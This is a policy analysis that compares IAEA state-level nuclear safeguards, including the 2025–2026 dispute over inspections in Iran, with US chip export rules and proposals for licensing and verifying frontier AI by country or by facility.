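The finding also concerns the number of planned activities, which can fall even when the amount of work rises. Suppose an old plan had ten one-day visits by one inspector, and the new one has eight two-day visits by two inspectors. The number of visits falls by a fifth, but the work rises from 10 person-days to 32.

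The total amount of inspection could not have grown much, whatever the path analysis had shown, because the IAEA explains that safeguards had to stay within the department's existing resources. If the new targets had required a fifth more inspections everywhere, the agency would have had to find cheaper measures, lower the targets or ask member states for money. The steady total therefore partly reflects the budget and is only partly evidence of how much inspection these states need.

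Worldwide totals have the same weakness. In 2023 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, which took inspectors more than 14,000 days, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency again reported more than 3,000 activities at over 1,300 sites for 2024, although Nuclear Engineering International noted that the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards were still growing. The totals would look the same whether the agency had become more efficient or was checking each site less thoroughly.

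Some savings would have happened without state-level planning. In 2017 and 2018 the IAEA designed random, short-notice inspections for a conversion plant in Argentina. It also developed a way to verify spent fuel movements in Pakistan, similar to one expected to reduce the time inspectors had to spend in Mexico. Argentina has no Additional Protocol, and Pakistan does not even have a CSA. Better cameras, seals and random schedules can reduce work under any type of agreement, so a fall in inspections does not necessarily result from state-level planning.

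Nearly all this evidence comes from the Secretariat or from a government that supports it. In 2019 the IAEA's External Auditor reviewed the agency's campaign to persuade more states to accept safeguards agreements and protocols. The auditor praised the progress and recommended only that the agency continue. The audit did not cover how the agency plans inspections.

### Why finding nothing proves little

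Although the IAEA can count its inspections, it cannot know how many secret plants it has missed. Several years without a discovery could mean that there were none to find or that it overlooked one.

Five years without finding a hidden enrichment plant is only slight evidence about how well the IAEA can detect one. Suppose that one state with the broader conclusion has such a plant. If the IAEA had a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year, it would still find nothing in five years about 33 per cent of the time. If the yearly chance were only 5 per cent, it would find nothing about 77 per cent of the time. And if every state were honest, the IAEA would find nothing at either detection rate.

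Parts of the system are easier to test. The IAEA already compares the results of different laboratories, and it can check whether inspectors measured as many items as the sampling plan required. It could also give several evaluation groups a file on an invented state, with a few clues to a secret plant among thousands of ordinary records. The share of groups that noticed the clues would measure the analysts' skill, but not how many clues a real government would accidentally reveal.

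### Iran after the strikes

In Iran the IAEA has had the opposite difficulty. It knows much of what it needs to check, but cannot get to it.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its CSA, saying that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and on 22 June the United States attacked three of them. The IAEA stopped inspections when the bombing started and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to the Director General's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

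Inspections partly recovered that autumn. In September the Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding that Iran comply fully with its safeguards agreement, and Iran cancelled the Cairo procedures the same day. Inspectors had nevertheless reached every undamaged facility by early 2026, according to Russia's permanent representative (Ulyanov, 2026).

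On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped again. From then until November, the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. In between, a memorandum between the United States and Iran briefly raised hopes. IAEA and Iranian officials held a first technical exchange in Switzerland, but a senior Iranian diplomat ruled out access to the bombed sites until a final agreement ended all sanctions (Xinhua, *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections*, 2026). Fighting resumed within weeks.

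The most serious gap concerns highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that when the first strikes began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At that enrichment, this stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran has not told the IAEA where the uranium is or how much of it survived. The timeliness goal for such material is one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter seven weeks after the first strikes. By the Board's meeting in November 2026, inspectors had not seen it for 17 months.

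The IAEA can still monitor sites by satellite. In early 2026 its analysts noticed regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The agency asked to visit, and Iran refused, citing the attacks on the site. Satellite images can show vehicles at a tunnel entrance, but not whether they are carrying uranium.

Path analysis can show roughly how much the chance of detection falls when inspectors lose access. In the invented example of a plutonium path, checks at a conversion plant and a reactor, together with the search for secret reprocessing, gave a 68 per cent chance of detection. If the state closes the plant and the reactor to inspectors, and they can learn nothing about either from outside, the chance falls to the 20 per cent provided by the search for secret reprocessing, and a better inspection plan cannot make up the difference.

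The IAEA knows so little partly because of the war and partly because Iran has restricted its access since 2021. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in June 2025, but the bombing started on the day inspectors were due to make their first visit, and they had to cancel it. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Since February 2021 Iran has also refused to submit the designs of new plants as early as the IAEA requires. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol that same month, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it makes and tests centrifuges, so the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran now has.

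### From the Board to the Security Council

The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored three Board resolutions on Iran after the first strikes.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Called for full compliance and regular reports on Iran's uranium |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Called for information and access without delay |
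| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that China, Niger and Russia cast the three votes against the November resolution. The same countries cast the three votes against the September resolution. The June text (IAEA, 2026) recalls the 2025 non-compliance finding and states that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. The September resolution also sent two earlier resolutions and the Director General's latest report to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

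Iran's ambassador told the Board before the September vote that the draft was a political tool. He said Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not carry them out while under attack (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state suspend a treaty when performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. He added that the IAEA had stopped inspecting first, for safety reasons, and had never reported that any material was diverted.

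Russia and China supported him. In the Iranian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), the three governments called the finding of June 2025 "politically motivated" and said it had paved the way for the attacks. They saw no legal basis for the referral and wanted guarantees against further strikes before Iran extended its cooperation. Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador, had told the Board in June that his government did not dispute that the safeguards agreement was binding, but that the agreement made no provision for an emergency of this kind.

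The four Western governments replied that the duties of both Iran and the Board were mandatory. In their joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), they pointed out that the IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board had repeatedly postponed the report since June 2025 to give Iran time, and Iran had responded by allowing less access. In a second statement that month, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), a speaker for the same four governments added that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevented inspectors from entering the damaged sites.

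Politics clearly affected the timing. If the Board had a duty to report Iran in June 2025, it spent 15 months deciding when to do so. The United States, one of the sponsors, had bombed the plants that it now wanted inspectors to enter. The four governments' point about technical and nuclear safety does not address the danger of another air raid, which the United States could reduce. Iran also has a reason to be careful with information, because a list of places where the uranium is now stored would be useful to anyone planning another attack. It told the IAEA that it was worried about confidentiality after the United States offered up to 20 million dollars for information on its nuclear programme.

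But political timing does not make the finding wrong. It concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the IAEA had spent years investigating before the war (Al-Monitor, 2026). Najafi's point about diversion does not refute it either, because a state can break its agreement by failing to declare or explain material, even if nobody shows that the material went into a weapon.

The claim that Iran cannot perform its duties is strongest for the bombed plants while attacks continue. It is weaker for the ten undamaged facilities outside Bushehr, most of which are research reactors, laboratories and stores. Inspectors reached these between the wars, and they also visited Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, days after Iran told the Board that it could not give safe access to its bombed facilities. The Vienna Convention's rule on impossibility applies when something indispensable for carrying out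 a treaty no longer exists, and Iran has not said that its enriched uranium no longer exists. The rule on changed circumstances suits Iran's case better. But Iran's parliament and president suspended cooperation by law, and neither rule explains why they would do that if Iran was merely unable to cooperate.

Ukraine's situation is partly comparable, since it is also at war and inspectors cannot reach some of its material. Yet the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, says the IAEA's field work enabled the agency to draw a safeguards conclusion for Ukraine in 2025. The agency could not draw a conclusion for Iran's previously declared material at key facilities. Ukraine's government wants the inspectors there, and it has less reason than Iran does to fear that their reports will help an enemy choose targets.

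The referral has not changed Iran's position. A day after the vote, Russia's UN envoy said Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran to return "under any circumstances", according to The National (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), which covered Grossi's address to the Council on 27 October, reported that observers regarded the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. A similar referral in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's president as saying in September that the country was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

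In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring under the threat of attack, but promised to resume its full obligations once legal and practical conditions allowed. The IAEA suggested gradual steps. At the Board meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). Najafi replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect (Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that its Supreme Leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

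### How much of this concerns state-level planning?

Very little of the dispute depends on the state-level concept. Iran's CSA, in force since 1974, obliges Iran to account for its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. The monthly goal for highly enriched uranium comes from the older, uniform system. Under the Safeguards Criteria, the IAEA would have made the same requests, and Iran could have refused them in the same way.

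Like Brazil and Egypt, Iran had no state-level approach at the end of 2019, when its relationship with the IAEA was beginning to break down. Governments also divided differently over Iran than over the state-level concept. Argentina, for example, co-sponsored the September resolution, although it has no Additional Protocol and had reason to fear that the IAEA would use the concept to impose one.

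The case does expose a weakness of planning by country that uniform rules do not share. A state-level approach depends on estimates of what the state can do and how quickly, and these estimates go out of date when inspectors lose access. To estimate how long Iran would need to enrich its uranium further in secret, analysts have to guess how many centrifuges it has built since February 2021, how many the bombing destroyed, and whether it has installed any at a new site. With so little information, a cautious planner would assume that a secret plant already exists, which is what the IAEA assumed about every state when it wrote the Safeguards Criteria.

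## Export controls and licensing proposals that sort countries for AI

No international body yet inspects data centres as the IAEA inspects reactors. Governments have sorted countries for AI mainly to decide who may buy advanced chips. The most detailed attempt, a US rule of January 2025, put every country into one of three groups, but the US government dropped it after four months. Researchers have proposed other schemes, including one in which an international body would certify whole countries and others that would regulate chips and training runs and hardly rank countries.

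### What an AI licence would permit

A licence for frontier AI would permit its holder to train or release the most capable models, or to run the computers that produce them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of licence, with different holders.

| Licence | Holder | Suggested threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To develop and deploy a model | Developer of the model | More than 10²⁴ operations in training | Tell the regulator in advance about data, methods and hardware, and evaluate the risks |
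| To train large models at all | AI company | An amount of computing still to be set | Secure systems and a record of following the rules |
| To operate a large data centre | Data centre operator | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | Refuse unlicensed customers, account for chips and report frontier training |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as an addition. A company that rents computing power from a data centre would need the first two licences, and the data centre's owner would need the third.

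An export licence permits the shipment of specific goods to a specific buyer, and the seller usually applies for it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a government that controls their sale can influence which countries train such models. The United States has this power because American companies design most of these chips, and because its rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

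### The three groups of the AI Diffusion Framework

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the rule in the last week of the Biden administration.

The rule measures computing power by a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores 15,824, so dividing one of the rule's limits by that number gives the equivalent number of H100s.

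| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 others, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Companies from the group could generally buy without a licence if they certified how they would use the chips |
| Middle | Every country in neither of the other groups | Licences likely up to a total of about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025–27, and a policy of denial above that |
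| Restricted | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

A buyer in the middle group could also get about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. BIS considered this far too few to train the most advanced models.

The cap was the same for every country in the middle group, whatever its population. It came to roughly one H100 for every 8 people in Iceland and one for every 29,000 in India. BIS wanted to keep frontier training clusters out of these countries, and the number of chips a cluster needs does not depend on the country's population. A uniform cap suited that aim, though it looks absurd as a way of sharing out a useful technology.

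BIS chose the favoured countries because their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and because their business environments would encourage companies to use AI in the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. A country can meet the first criterion by policing its exports better, but the second depends on its relations with Washington. The IAEA says its staff must leave out that kind of consideration when they plan inspections.

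A government in the middle group could get its cap raised to as much as double by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the list of countries that had done so was still empty in late February 2025, six weeks after the rule took effect.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. Exporters needed a licence to send the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations abroad. BIS would normally refuse licences for countries outside the favoured group, although companies from that group could store such weights in middle-group countries under strict security. Published weights were exempt, as were the weights of any model less capable than the best published one. Customers abroad could still use the most advanced models over the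 internet.

### How a trusted company could build past the cap

The country caps were less strict than they looked, because BIS offered two authorisations to companies that met its security requirements.

A company based anywhere outside the restricted group could apply to become a "national validated end user". In each country where it was authorised, it could have up to about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep such companies about a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. Several companies could be authorised in the same country, and their chips did not count against its cap. One such company could therefore eventually have more than six times as many chips as all the country's ordinary licence holders combined.

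Only companies based in the favoured group could get "universal" status, which let them build data centres in any country outside the restricted group without a separate authorisation for each. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power within the favoured group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

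An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep 500,000 at home and could place up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. If it bought more chips for its American data centres, it could also build more abroad. The amount of computing power in a middle-group country could thus depend more on the business plans of a few American companies than on its own government's actions.

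The rule therefore set a default for each country, let companies earn exceptions, and required each data centre to meet security conditions. A company's country still limited which exceptions it could earn, since only companies from the favoured group of countries could apply for universal status.

### Protests and replacement

The first, favoured group included ten of the European Union's 27 members, among them France, Germany and Spain. Poland, Portugal and Austria were in the second group. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but a German buyer using the exemption had to certify that it would not pass the chips on to a Polish company without permission from BIS. It also had to promise not to rent such a company enough computing power to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. A Polish company could not avoid these restrictions by building in Germany, because the exemption excluded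 companies with headquarters outside the favoured group.

On the day BIS announced the rule, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected to its restrictions on some EU states, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland's government also protested. BIS could reply that it had published its criteria, and that Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. But it did not publish an assessment of Poland or Portugal against those criteria, so their governments, like states that ask the IAEA about their state-level approach, could see the result but not the reasoning.

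In May 2025, shortly before exporters were due to start complying, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised to rescind the rule formally and write a new one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Exporters never had to obey the country caps, so there is no evidence of whether they would have slowed anyone down or persuaded governments to offer assurances.

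The formal rescission took another 18 months. In the meantime it was unclear which parts of the rule still applied, especially those that restated older policy. At the end of May 2026 BIS confirmed that a subsidiary of a China-based parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever had a gap.

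A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removes most of the 2025 framework, including the controls on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). It restores earlier licence requirements for several existing lists of countries that concern BIS, including those under arms embargo. It also adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass chips on. Poland and Portugal are on none of these lists, so the division the Commission complained about is gone.

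In the five added countries, whether a licence is needed depends on the owner's nationality as well as the location. A Malaysian company needs a licence to receive advanced chips for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, while a qualifying American company in the same city does not, although the exporter must report the sale.

The same rule regulates data centres in any country according to where their customers are based. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already providing that much when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips remotely in third countries.

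A data centre in Germany can therefore come under this control because of its customers, even though Germany is on none of the lists. A government on one of the lists could improve its case for removal by policing resale, but the US government alone decides whether that is enough. It has reorganised the country groups twice in less than two years.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would give countries a clearer way to improve their standing. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own regulators) rather than companies or projects. To qualify, a country would have to write the agreed standards, including the three kinds of licence, into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them.

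The licensing proposals are modeled mainly on aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits how well each government oversees its airlines and airports and publishes the results. It cannot ground a plane, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short.

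Under a certification scheme for AI, participating states would refuse imports of AI products, and of other goods whose supply chains include AI, from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually requires other governments to act together, and each would rather leave the burden to someone else. With this condition, the restrictions would apply automatically, and a government that ignored them would lose its own certificate.

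National regulators would issue the licences and deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues present this as a major difference from the IAEA, whose own inspectors visit plants. They expect it to reassure governments that fear foreign inspectors would steal their companies' secrets. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the new organisation to monitor its companies, which would also make certification easier to get.

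The organisation would assess something similar to one of the IAEA's six state-specific factors, the capability of the national accounting system. For the IAEA, a weak system means more work for inspectors. Under the AI proposal, a weak regulator could cause every company in the country to lose access to foreign markets, including companies with excellent safety practices. Certification would also do little to identify a careless company in a country whose regulator is good overall.

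The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can see where a ship is registered, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Enforcement would also depend on which countries were outside the system. Most countries could refuse AI products from a small uncertified state, but few would readily give up American ones if the United States failed its audit. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large markets left, the stricter version of the agreement could break down.

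A country could nevertheless change its standing more directly than under the American rules, by passing laws and hiring competent regulators. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for getting chips but probably not sufficient, because exporting governments also consider other factors.

### A treaty that counts chips and training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty to regulate training runs and computing clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in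 a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters.

At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore easily do a run that needs approval, but would need a very long time to complete a banned one.

This works only if training methods stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the two-year run would take about 27 days. They therefore want the agreement to restrict research on better methods too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses their draft to examine how a technical body with staff from certain member countries could verify those restrictions.

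A country's standing under the draft depends mainly on whether it has joined. Sales of AI chips would normally be approved for members and refused for non-members. Most countries could therefore change their standing by signing and following the rules.

Chipmaking equipment is an exception. One member could sell it to another only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed unanimously, after assessing the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. The worry is reasonable because a factory produces chips for years, but assessing that risk requires judging a particular government's intentions, which the IAEA says its path analysis avoids.

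The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, and inspectors from both would have to approve every monitored training run in any member country. Unlike the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, they would accept the same limits as everyone else, in this case on training. But another country could not get a seat on the council just by complying.

| Scheme | Main unit | Can a country change its standing by its own acts? |
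|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework, 2025 | Country, with exceptions for companies | In part, by giving assurances to raise its cap |
| US rules since November 2026 | Country, company headquarters and a data centre's customers | Only by persuading Washington |
| Trager and colleagues | Country, with licences for models, companies and data centres inside it | Yes, by adopting and enforcing the standards |
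| Scher and colleagues | Training run and chip cluster | Yes, by joining, but not for chipmaking equipment or council seats |

Other recent work focuses more on how to check that members keep an agreement than on which countries belong in which group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not running a large training job, and tell whether a model's evaluation results are authentic. These methods could support an agreement with or without country tiers.

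### What the proposals take from the IAEA

Much of this literature cites the IAEA, usually for its tools. Scher and colleagues mention its cameras and seals as precedents for monitoring data centres, and model their Executive Council on its Board. They also suggest copying its arrangement with Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT but accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a treaty that could not include it would have a large gap.

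*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the IAEA's mix of monitoring methods as a model for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar mix but adds that the IAEA depends on the consent of states and cannot enforce anything by itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that an AI agency could start small, as the IAEA did when its first safeguards rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

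*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an international body that would combine checks built into chips with IAEA-style oversight. It warns that without shared institutions, poorer countries might use the verification technology but have no say in how it is governed. Its account of safeguards is partly mistaken because it attributes design checks and environmental sampling to the Additional Protocol, though the IAEA also carries out both in countries without one.

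*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) comes closer to the reasoning behind the state-level concept. It adopts the IAEA's distinction between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. For AI, inspectors would have to confirm what the declared chips are doing and also look for undeclared chips. But a treaty could adopt this distinction and still treat every member alike.

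*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) appears to be the only one of these works that mentions state-level approaches. It describes the IAEA's shift from facilities to states, and says that an Additional Protocol does not greatly change the process at declared facilities. This is true of the accounting steps but not of the number of visits under integrated safeguards. Scher and colleagues let monitoring vary between data centres, according to how likely each is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. They do not propose lighter checks based on a country's record of compliance.

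## Licensing AI by country, by facility or by both

The IAEA inspects a state's power reactors less often once it has drawn the broader conclusion about that state. A body that licenses frontier AI could likewise set lighter or heavier conditions for everyone in a country based on that country's standing (a country tier). Or it could set the same conditions for every data centre of a given size in any country (a facility tier), much as the IAEA did for reactors under the Safeguards Criteria. A hybrid would set a common minimum for every site and vary the other checks by country.

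### One data centre in two countries

Suppose that Ardia and Belmark, the invented countries with identical reactors, also have identical data centres owned by the same careful cloud company. Each data centre has the equivalent of 20,000 H100 chips and draws about 20 megawatts. At a realistic but optimistic speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Ardia has an experienced AI regulator and lets international inspectors look for undeclared chips anywhere. Belmark has a new, understaffed regulator and admits inspectors only to declared sites.

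The inspectorate has 48 person-days a year for the two countries. A visit to a data centre or a search for hidden chips elsewhere in the country takes two inspectors two days, so the inspectorate can carry out 12 visits and searches in all. Each visit has a 20 per cent chance of exposing an unlicensed training run. Each search has a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster in Ardia but only a 10 per cent chance in Belmark, where inspectors must rely on satellite images and trade records. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the chances are independent.

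| Design | Visits to Ardia's data centre | Searches in Ardia | Visits to Belmark's data centre | Searches in Belmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility tier | 6 (74%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (74%) | 0 (0%) |
| Country tier | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 5 (67%) | 5 (41%) |
| Hybrid | 3 (49%) | 2 (36%) | 4 (59%) | 3 (27%) |

The percentages are the chances of detecting that kind of violation within a year.

Under the facility tier, the company has the same duties in both countries. It lists its chips, announces large training runs in advance, protects its models from theft and lets inspectors in about every two months. This gives the best chance of catching misuse of either data centre, but inspectors would never find a cluster in a warehouse across town.

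The company runs both sites in the same way, but the country tier treats them differently. In Ardia it files one report a year and gets one visit, while in Belmark it needs approval for every large run and gets five visits. If the company turned dishonest, it would have an 80 per cent chance of going undetected in Ardia.

The hybrid gives every country at least three visits and two searches, and Belmark gets one more of each. The hybrid's best figure is lower than the facility tier's, but its worst is 27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the country tier and 0 for the facility tier.

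If all four kinds of violation are equally likely, the average chance of detection is 43 per cent under the hybrid and 37 per cent under each of the others. The country tier does better than the hybrid only if a violation is more than about twice as likely in Belmark as in Ardia. An inspectorate that prefers the country tier therefore has to estimate how likely each country is to host a violation, which comes close to judging governments' intentions.

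### The case for sorting by country

The best argument for country tiers is that inspectors can't find a hidden data centre by inspecting the declared ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: stopping misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding chips already hidden. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the clusters that matter get smaller.

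A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling units for a cluster of 1,000 resemble those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better, but they would be looking for sites that their owners were trying to hide.

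The world's untraced chips could fill many such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that identified companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 1,000 clusters of 1,000 chips each. To find these clusters, inspectors would need a country's electricity data, import records and informants, and some governments will provide much more of this than others.

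National oversight also differs between countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that a quarter of the legal instruments in its sample cover only one sector, such as finance. A financial supervisor can impose AI duties on banks quickly because it already has power over them, but it has no power over an independent data centre. Where no national authority checks an operator's reports, international inspectors have good reason to visit more often.

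Sorting countries can also free inspectors for this work. According to the IAEA, the 53 states under integrated safeguards in 2014 had 75 per cent of all safeguarded nuclear material but accounted for about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states with a CSA and no Additional Protocol had 2 per cent of the material and accounted for more than 20 per cent of the budget. Per unit of material, the IAEA spent about 15 times as much on the second group. This gap overstates what the lighter schedules saved, because even a state with little material needs some inspection, and the second group included Iran.

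### The case for sorting by facility

Under a facility tier, a company planning a data centre can work out its duties from the number of chips before it chooses a country. A country tier can raise its costs for reasons outside its control. The careful company in Belmark gets five visits because the regulator is short of staff, a shortage the company can't fix by improving its own security. If such companies move to Ardia, Belmark keeps the careless ones, and its regulator loses the chance to learn from well-run sites.

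A facility tier is also harder to politicise, because two officials who count the same chips should get the same answer. Countries are harder to rank. The mapping of twenty jurisdictions describes their arrangements as "not a ranking from weak to strong". To sort them into tiers, somebody would have to decide, for example, how to weigh having a licensing law against having a well-funded regulator but no such law. Governments already suspect that such decisions would depend on alliances. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai warns that the United States appears to be moving towards a licensing system in which a country may need White House approval to train its own frontier models.

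Supporters of facility tiers also have a partial answer to the problem of hidden sites. Almost all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, and only three firms make the high-speed memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That would weaken the case for permanent country tiers. But any chips missed in that search would become more dangerous every year as training methods improved, and the tracking would depend on customs officers and regulators whose competence varies by country.

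### What would carry over from nuclear safeguards

Nobody has run a state-level inspection system for AI, so the case for copying the IAEA's rests on analogy. Each part of the IAEA's system has a plausible counterpart in AI, but some of these counterparts would require inspectors to observe things they cannot yet observe well.

| Part of the nuclear system | Counterpart for AI | What inspectors would have to observe |
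|---|---|---|
| Baseline agreement | Every country declares its large data centres and training runs | Which chips are present, and whether the declared work accounts for their use |
| Wider access | Searches for undeclared computing | Cooling equipment, unexplained power use, deliveries of chips, hidden rooms |
| Yearly conclusion | A finding of no undeclared computing or unlicensed training in the country | Whether chips sold match chips found, and whether every discrepancy has an explanation |
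| Analysis of routes | A list of ways to reach a dangerous capability from that country | Chips, skilled staff, computing rented abroad, access to existing models |
| Closed list of factors | The only grounds for more or fewer inspections | Dates of reports, refusals of access, the regulator's own inspection records |

**The baseline agreement.** Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, owners of clusters would declare them to their national authorities, which would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a confidential "hardware inventory report" covering chips, memory, networking and cooling, based on the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant gives the IAEA. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international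 body has the power to demand it.

An inventory shows what a data centre could do, but not how it is being used. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes checking the work itself without exposing trade secrets, using special hardware in data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre that can run confidential checks. Visits could start sooner, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a finding that the strictest kind of AI audit, designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

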